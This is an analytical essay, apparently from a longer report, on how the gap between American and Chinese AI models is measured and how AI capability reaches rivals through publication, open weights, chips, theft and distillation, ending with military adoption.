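The 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a rating for each model, on a scale like the one chess players use. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the stronger side. Stanford's 2.7 percent was a difference of 39 points, so the chance that a voter prefers the leading model is

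1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters preferred the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons, which is a small lead.

The percentage means very little because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. The ratings were around 1,450, so the 39-point gap is 2.7 percent. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would become almost 9 percent.

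Arena votes also don't measure the full range of a model's ability. If both models can answer a visitor's question, the vote depends on style and small differences in quality. Models that nearly tie on Arena may therefore still differ greatly on work that only one of them can do.

### How CAISI measures ability

On May 1, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US testing center within the Commerce Department, published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many students and questions. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions.

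Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the models' abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28.

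A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12. CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase for every 400 points, which gives about 14. At either value, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the time a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The advantage looks different on other tasks:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds (calculated from the 460-point gap) |
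|---|---|
| 10% of the time | about 60% |
| 50% | about 93% |
| 90% | about 99% |

Easy tests therefore hide the gap. On three high school mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Using a single number also assumes that a model's advantage is the same on every kind of task, which is untrue here. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of science problems, 74 percent to 72, and much worse on abstract puzzles, 46 to 63. If CAISI had given science more weight and puzzles less, DeepSeek's total would have been higher. CAISI reported similarly uneven results in December 2025 for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It narrowly beat the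 older GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, 93 percent to 92, but solved 40 percent of a set of cybersecurity challenges while GPT-5 solved 74 percent.

### From points to months

CAISI measures the gap as the time since American models reached the Chinese model's current ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

This conversion depends on how fast the leading state's models have been improving. American models had gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. If they had improved half as fast, a 460-point gap would have equaled about sixteen months. When the leading state speeds up, the gap can grow in points while staying the same or shrinking in months.

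DeepSeek's own technical report gave a much smaller gap. On the benchmarks it chose to publish, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results. The difference could arise without any cheating by DeepSeek, since companies prefer to publish the tests on which their models do well, and a model trained partly on the outputs of stronger ones may also score unevenly.

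The research organization Epoch AI uses a related method to combine many benchmarks into one index. In data through December 2025, it found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. This comparison does not quite measure the gap between American and Chinese models, because some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

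Epoch's scores also show that such figures are not accurate to the month. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's next version did no better in mid-November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 a few days later. A Chinese model scoring 150 would thus be level with August and one scoring 151 with November, so a single point moves the estimate by about three months. Epoch's range of uncertainty for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. Much of that uncertainty is probably common to all the models, so their ranking is more certain than their exact scores.

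### Six measurements of one model

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and several organizations tested it within weeks, so their methods can be compared directly. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with older American models overall and on cybersecurity alone.

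The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also looked at cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on a general index, and its *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports a score of 51 for GLM-5.2.

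| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.2 was about level with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | coding | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | three weeks to two months |
| CAISI | overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | six months |
| CAISI | cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | four months |
| UK AISI | short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | four months |
| UK AISI | long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under seven months |
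| Artificial Analysis | general index | no direct match | 5 points behind the best available model |

The government testers' estimates all fall between four and seven months, and the developer's estimate is again the shortest. The gap in the last row depends on which American model counts. Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored Opus 4.8 at 56 and Claude Fable 5 at 60, but Fable 5 was unavailable that week. The gap was 5 points using Opus 4.8 and 9 using Fable 5.

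UK AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. But it warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was level with models from before those jumps.

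### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

A month later, a Chinese model seemed to have caught up. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to Arena, where Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argued that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that he thought the model had overturned the usual estimate that China was six to eight months behind.

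Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* About two thirds of the benchmarks tested vision or work with software tools, and none tested cybersecurity or difficult mathematics. Scaling01 calculated a gap of about one and a half months on the Artificial Analysis index and four to five months on Epoch's index, which gives more weight to hard tasks. Kimi K3 did badly on Epoch's test of advanced mathematics, where it was behind a seven-month-old American model.

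A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part, models attacked a simulated company network. A complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. The best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven.

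The other part measured how far a model could get in exploiting known software flaws. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of result in 0 of 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 of 41 for the best American models. Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7 percent and still produce a score of 0, but chance can't explain the difference between 0 and 20.

The testers estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from this one benchmark, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, and an average of 17 steps is hard to interpret because some steps are much harder than others. Still, the test is good evidence against the claim that China had caught up in general. China had caught up at some tasks, such as building web pages and writing code that makes AI chips run efficiently, so a state that needs an AI model for those tasks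 may face no gap.

### How long until the rival has today's best model?

CAISI and UK AISI measure how long ago the leading state reached the ability its rival has now. A military planner usually wants to know how long the rival will need to reach the leading state's current ability, which can be much longer.

In July 2026 scaling01 calculated the gap both ways. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch's index, looking back. If Chinese models kept improving at their recent rate, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic launched it in April 2026, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. The backward-looking figure did not reflect the big jump that Mythos Preview made. The forecast has weaknesses too, since it extends a straight line and relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

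Either way, the gap is much shorter than the life of a weapon. Even fourteen months is less than a tenth of the fifteen years that the hypothetical combat aircraft would take to enter service, and any particular AI advantage that exists now will almost certainly be gone by then. But in Epoch's data, Chinese models followed American ones for three years without passing them. This gives some support to the idea that a state can stay ahead by renewing its lead, though three years is a short record and the gap varied by more than a factor of three.

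### The gap in December 2026

The reported gap kept shrinking until early October. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In September an American expert told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile" (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). On October 9 China Daily put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

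Less than three weeks later, a new version of the Artificial Analysis index showed a gap of 12 points, instead of 3, between the leader and the best open-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, about 21 percent lower. The gap grew mainly because the tests had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) had raised the share of the score that comes from private questions or hidden answers to 60 percent, and had added tasks in which a model works for a long time on real software or a scientific problem.

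In the spring, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 52. By June, a revised index gave them 55 and 44, which widened the gap from 8 points to 11.

The gap may be larger on new tests because the old ones had become so easy that both sides scored near the top. Chinese developers may also have trained their models toward the public questions. Artificial Analysis worried about such training in general, and had already announced in September that it was adding private questions to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Either cause would widen the gap on harder private tests, so the total scores can't distinguish between them.

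Since the October change, the gap has also widened on the same set of tests. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that by December 8 the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47. The best American score rose by 7 points in about six weeks and the best Chinese score by 1, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18. The commentary's comparison with a 4-point gap in January is misleading because the January figure comes from the old index.

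Six weeks is too short to establish a trend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all just released new models, and the gap tends to look largest right after such releases. Some Chinese models were also improving quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42, ten points more than its predecessor.

The gap is larger on long tasks that a model has to complete on its own. Huxiu reports a test of independent scientific work on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. The gap was also larger in October for anyone relying on downloadable models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were not yet public. Yang (杨亮, 2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, notes that the best models with public parameters scored only 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

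The December gap is harder to give in months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months in a report, according to a Chinese translation on Huxiu, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). CAISI's estimates earlier in the year were eight months and then six, and the gap in points has grown since. Six to nine months is a reasonable guess for general ability.

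### Are the tests fair to Chinese models?

CAISI is part of the US government, so its results could be biased in either direction. A result showing Chinese models well behind would suit officials who want to advertise American success, but those who want money for a race have a reason to exaggerate the rival, as in the missile scare of the 1950s. CAISI also took steps that helped the Chinese models. It reproduced the developers' published results on a science benchmark to check that it was running the models properly, and it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics by 5 to 10 percent.

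The best answer to this objection is that a Chinese state research institute, which has little reason to favor American companies, also ranks American models ahead. In December 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in its own tests, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (IT之家), *中国信通院12月大模型评测* (2026). MiniMax M4, in tenth place, was the only Chinese model in the top ten. It was about level with leading American models on mathematics and science questions, the same uneven pattern that CAISI found. The ranking supports the finding that American models lead, but it does not show by how many months.

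Undisclosed benchmarks are a more serious problem. Nobody outside CAISI can check whether the tasks in PortBench are fair or whether the scoring has errors. But developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a public software benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 81, while on PortBench it scored 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. Training on public tasks could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but so could PortBench being harder. The evidence for a gap also includes the public benchmark on which Kimi K3 scored 0 of 41.

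Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance. The Chinese institute found that a model's score could change by up to 14.5 points depending on the software that ran it and gave it tools. UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it had not tried to optimize them. A state that seriously wanted to use such a model would optimize it. CAISI and UK AISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's weak safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. The true gap may therefore be somewhat smaller than measured, although more effort would presumably improve the American models too.

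Cost also matters, because cheap retries can make up for a weaker model if success is possible at all and easy to recognize. At the prices UK AISI used in July, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Claude attempt would have bought about 70 with DeepSeek. By December, the cost advantage had reversed for at least some models. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 15 points higher for $1.01.

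All of these estimates compare models that companies have announced or given to testers. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch, and the launch was restricted. In *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online discussion from that spring, one participant put the gap at under two months without Mythos, and another thought it was about six months if unreleased models were counted. Public tests probably understated the American lead at that time.

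Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know less about them. The participant who estimated six months assumed that Moonshot releases its models within a couple of weeks of finishing them, which would make any hidden lead small. That was a guess about one company, and it would not cover a model that the Chinese armed forces had trained or adapted for themselves.

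## How AI capability reaches rivals

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models since 2023, with far less computing power. Their own engineering explains part of this. The rest came from outside, through published research, downloadable models, experienced people, imported chips and the answers American models give to paying customers. A leading state can slow the transfer of capability through some of these routes much more than through others.

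### Why AI is harder to withhold than uranium

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, argued in a March 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI capability spreads quickly. Physicists have understood nuclear fission for most of a century, yet only nine states have built a bomb. Dotterrer's explanation is that enriched uranium and precision equipment are scarce and other states can block their sale. AI developers need chips and engineers as well as ideas, but chips are sold commercially around the world in growing supply, and developers publish their methods in unusual detail. Dotterrer calls this "idea fluidity" and concludes that rivals now replicate breakthroughs in months or even weeks, rather than the years or decades they used to need.

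Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because uranium is scarce and partly because some states that could have built a bomb, such as Japan and Germany, chose not to. In the 1940s, American control of the known uranium ore delayed the Soviet Union much less than analysts expected, because the Soviets found their own. Scarce materials are less of a barrier to a large, determined state than to most others.

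### Published research and open-weight models

Once a method is published, a rival needs only the time to reproduce it and train a model with it. Dotterrer counts nearly 45,000 AI papers on the main public archive in 2025, up from about 12,500 in 2021. Most papers change little, so efficiency is a better measure of progress. According to Dotterrer, developers each year need only about a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same performance.

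The spread of new methods alone can't explain how close China is to the United States. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article on AI policy, Abiri (2025) puts American AI computing power at about ten times China's. Suppose a trailing state has a tenth of the leader's computing power and learns every new method at once. If new methods cut the computing power needed to match a given model threefold each year, the trailing state can match today's best model after t years, where 3^t = 10, or about 2.1 years. The measured gap is well under one year. American companies divide their chips among competing models and many users, and Chinese developers keep adding chips, which would account for some of the difference, but other routes probably contribute too.

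Dotterrer's examples of openly published ideas are the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), step-by-step reasoning, and training on human feedback, which all appeared between 2017 and 2022. Since then, American companies have become more guarded about what they publish. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), many of them hide their models' reasoning so that rivals cannot train on it. Chinese developers have been more open. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, other Chinese companies built on its methods within months. Publication may now help Chinese companies keep up with one another more than it helps them learn the newest American methods.

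Open-weight releases transfer capability even faster, because the recipient skips the training. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved versions within weeks. But American companies no longer supply most of the open-weight models people download. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) attributes 60.5 percent of open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single model family to Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen alone made up nearly half. American open-weight models are therefore a minor source of capability for China, while Chinese ones may be the main source for a third country that could never train a frontier model.

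### Researchers and stolen weights

Engineers who change jobs bring their new employers know-how that published papers leave out. Gilli and Gilli thought that such know-how made jet engines hard to copy. Abiri points out that trade secret law does not stop people from using their general skills for a new employer. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, so many of them could plausibly work in either China or the United States.

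China appears to have gained more by keeping its researchers than by luring them back. Dotterrer cites a survey in which the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. Researchers also moved between countries less over those years. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1 had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied nowhere else. A state that trains its own experts depends less on drawing researchers back from abroad, which the leading state can do little to prevent. The survey ends in 2022, though, before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

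Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, would be the most abrupt route. The weights are files, so a thief who copies them gets the whole model at once, without the filters that the developer runs around it. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not learn how to build the next one. Abiri mentions a 2023 breach in which someone stole internal details of OpenAI's work. Neither that breach nor the LLaMA leak is known to have given a rival state a closed frontier model. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because an intelligence service that succeeded would keep quiet about it, as the Soviet Union did about its spies in the Manhattan Project. According to CNAS, American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights since the breach and the leak.

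### Chips and export controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese developers can still get chips through legal sales or smuggling, or rent computing time on chips in other countries. In December 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Dotterrer notes that 18 of the world's 20 largest AI computing clusters at the time ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation.

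Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained restricted, but in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had gained access to some of them. Smuggling is hard to measure because buyers and sellers both hide it, and a single allegation doesn't show how much occurs in total.

The controls seem to limit China's computing power despite these leaks. CNAS describes the deficit as large and growing. Dotterrer thinks the American advantage is less decisive than it looks, because of the H200 sales and because China has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity and is adding capacity fifteen times as fast. But spare electricity is of limited use while China is short of chips. It will matter more if Chinese factories can make enough chips, even inefficient ones.

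The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Within the month, LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This early example shows that a developer can train a useful model without Nvidia chips, but it doesn't establish that LongCat is near the frontier, because popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as quality.

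Abiri goes further and argues that controls may strengthen the rival. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model comparable to one from OpenAI, using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. Its full development costs were probably much higher. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation among those affected by the controls. But that study is about chip companies' research, so it can't show how much better Chinese AI models would be if their developers could buy all the chips they wanted.

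The number of chips a state has also limits how many copies of a model it can run at once. Two states may have the same open-weight model, but the one with ten times the chips can analyze far more intelligence reports or search far more software for flaws. Tests of single models don't measure this advantage. Dotterrer's contrast with uranium is therefore right about getting some chips, but much less convincing about getting as many as the leading state has.

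### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distill a model it doesn't own by sending it many prompts and training on the responses.

CNAS describes four ways to use the stronger model to train a weaker one. Developers can use its answers as new training text. They can also train on its written reasoning, where they can get it, to show the weaker model how to reach an answer. They can use the stronger model to filter errors out of existing data, or to grade the weaker model's attempts while that model learns by trial and error. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder, because it takes a strong model to judge, for example, whether a large program still works after a rewrite.

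Distillation can save a lot of money, though some comparisons exaggerate how much. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford team started from Meta's already trained Llama model, so the $600 paid only for the last step. A distiller still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it.

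### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

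The US government then made the same accusation. In an April memo, Kratsios accused actors, mostly Chinese, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. In July he accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six companies and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. At the end of that month OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of another campaign, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence of the link.

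Anthropic offered the most specific evidence. It traced accounts through network addresses and technical data attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is fairly persuasive, but Anthropic holds the records, competes with the companies it accused and campaigns for the chip controls that it says its findings support.

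The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the US government's accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights" (quoted in TechRadar). Researchers said there was no evidence for the July accusation, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

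Outsiders have looked for traces of distillation in the models' writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the company behind a piece of AI writing. The best were right for 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason. However, a model could also pick up Claude's style from the many Claude texts on the internet, and a similar style doesn't show that two models have similar abilities.

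A statistical test in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) gave ambiguous results for DeepSeek's R1. An OpenAI model and an earlier Alibaba model both ranked near the top among its possible sources. The test assumes that each model learned from a single teacher model, which is probably wrong for most real models, and the paper calls its results preliminary.

### How much does distillation help?

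CNAS argues that the amounts were large enough to matter. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one stage of training R1. CNAS concludes that, even divided among three companies, the total would exceed that figure by orders of magnitude.

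But the exchanges were divided very unequally among the companies, and DeepSeek had less than 1 percent of them. If its exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's own examples contained. On the same assumption, MiniMax collected roughly 120 to 325 billion. These figures are good evidence that distillation mattered to MiniMax but weak evidence that it mattered to DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek had other campaigns that nobody detected.

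CNAS also argues that the companies surely gained something, because firms in a fiercely competitive market would not go to this much trouble for nothing. Measuring how much they gained would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the companies have. The public evidence therefore supports "a supplement" better than "the core", although the intelligence agencies may know more than they published.

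Anthropic believes that Chinese AI progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models, and that fast progress therefore does not prove that chip controls have failed. It adds that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. Training a model on the extracted answers does take such chips, but American servers generate the answers, which leaves Chinese chips free for other uses.

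A distiller also has to wait until it can use the stronger model, and then needs time to train its own. It can follow closely, but copying answers does little to help it get ahead. American companies can lengthen the delay by checking customers' identities and banning suspicious accounts. But some customers use these models through cloud providers, whose privacy promises may keep the model's developer from seeing who is asking what.

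### Which abilities fail to carry over

Hacking is the clearest candidate for an ability that is hard to copy by training on another model's answers. In the government tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 was much worse at exploiting software flaws than its general scores would predict. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters may be the reason. The filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get few answers to such requests. The testers had switched the filters off for the American models, so they measured an ability that ordinary customers could not use.

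If this is right, a leading state could sell access to its best models and still keep some dangerous abilities to itself. But Kimi K3 also did badly on advanced mathematics, which filters against cyberattacks don't explain. CNAS notes that Chinese models are similarly weak on abstract puzzles and thinks this could come from distillation or from companies concentrating on profitable skills. Another possible explanation is that any follower acquires the hardest abilities last.

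The protection may not have lasted long in any case. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored only 24 percent on the July exploit benchmark, where the best American models averaged 76 percent. Z.ai either obtained the ability through distillation that the filters failed to stop or developed it independently, which the filters could not have prevented.

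### How the lead could widen

A leading state might escape this pattern if AI did most of the research that produces better AI. Better models would then speed up the work on their successors, so an early lead would grow. Leading companies already use AI to write much of their code and do part of their research. CNAS warned in June that a critical threshold was approaching.

Whether such a lead grows depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. If each state's progress depends only on how good its own AI is, the trailing state follows the leader's path at a fixed delay, so a six-month lead stays six months. But the capability gap widens as progress accelerates. In early 2026 American models were gaining nearly 60 points a month on CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A six-month lead therefore amounted to about 360 points, which made the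 leader's odds of solving a task about 8 times as good. If automated research quadrupled the pace, the same lead would amount to 1,440 points, and the leader's odds would be about 4,000 times as good.

For the lead to grow in months too, the leader must move along the path faster than its rival, for example because it has more chips on which to run AI researchers. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and moves one and a half times as fast. In a year, it makes eighteen months of progress at the rival's pace while the rival makes twelve, so the lead doubles to twelve months. Chip controls would matter more in that case than they do now.

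Secrecy could also slow the spread of AI capability to rivals, since outsiders cannot distill a model that its developer keeps inside the company, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for six weeks. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaisons inside AI companies and to get exclusive use of breakthrough models before their public release. But a company that holds back its best model loses sales, and a competitor may launch first, so delays of weeks are easier to arrange than delays of years.

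The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened in late 2026, as would be expected if progress were compounding, but the timing of new American releases could also explain it. A gap that kept growing through several rounds of releases on both sides would be better evidence of compounding.

The same arithmetic applies if the rival speeds up. If it doubled its pace while the leader's stayed the same, it would erase a six-month lead in six months. Chinese developers are automating their research too. MiniMax says that M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training. Theft would also become more damaging, because someone who stole a model that could do AI research could use it to speed up their own. Theft could then erase a lead of a few months overnight, even if the leader had made great progress in those months.

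### Leads bought by cutting safety rules

Some officials and companies argue that the leading state should cut safety rules to move faster. Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks it assumes that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first improves security more than rushing harms it.

Abiri objects mainly to the idea that a lead in AI can last. In 2024 American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment and Chinese ones $9.3 billion, and the United States had roughly ten times the computing power. Yet the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Abiri reasons that if advantages that large did not secure a lead, saving a few months on safety reviews will not either, and a state that did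 so would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

The Arena percentages are poor evidence, since they depend on an arbitrary scale, and the gap has since widened on harder tests. But the argument requires only that a rival can match any particular advance within about a year, and the estimates of nine to fourteen months for Mythos Preview are roughly in line with that. Someone who favors cutting the rules could answer that a faster developer gains time again with every new model, but this is true only while the rival keeps its own rules.

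The length of the delay that rules cause also matters, and one of Abiri's own examples is awkward here. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while Chinese regulators finished a security assessment. Many estimates put the whole American lead at no more than that, so a slow review could decide who is ahead. But Abiri also reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardized. A state worried about its lead could therefore speed up its reviews instead of abolishing them. If it and its rival both abolished them, neither would gain ground, and both would have less carefully tested AI.

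## From better models to military advantage

A state with the best AI models may still fight no better than its rival. Its forces first have to adopt the models, which means building them into equipment, training and routines that units use. These changes then have to make the forces more effective against a particular opponent. Armed forces have failed at both steps with earlier technologies, and the wars in Iran and Ukraine now provide some evidence about AI.

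### Who benefits from an innovation

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at using battleships, so it saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield that attacks on its own. Carriers were hard to copy even after everyone understood the idea, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

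In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) uses the aircraft carrier to illustrate what he calls adoption capacity theory. The theory holds that who benefits from a military innovation, and how fast it spreads, depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit and whether a commercial market will drive that price down. Organizational change is hard if the innovation alters what a force thinks its job is, or lowers the status of the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Rich states can pay for expensive innovations that require little reorganization, but a rich and successful force may be the worst at reorganizing because it believes it is already ahead.

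Horowitz expected some uses of AI to be much easier to adopt than others. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began by using AI to search drone video, threatened nobody's career, but replacing a few crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten many. He pointed to the US Navy, which had a prototype of a stealthy armed drone that could fly from carriers but instead bought a drone tanker to refuel its crewed aircraft.

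Eight years later the prediction looks fairly accurate, since the AI system that American forces have used most visibly in war was developed from Project Maven. But Horowitz was writing about AI built for single tasks. A general-purpose model can help with almost any kind of staff work without changing who is in command, so headquarters may be able to adopt it more easily than the theory suggests.

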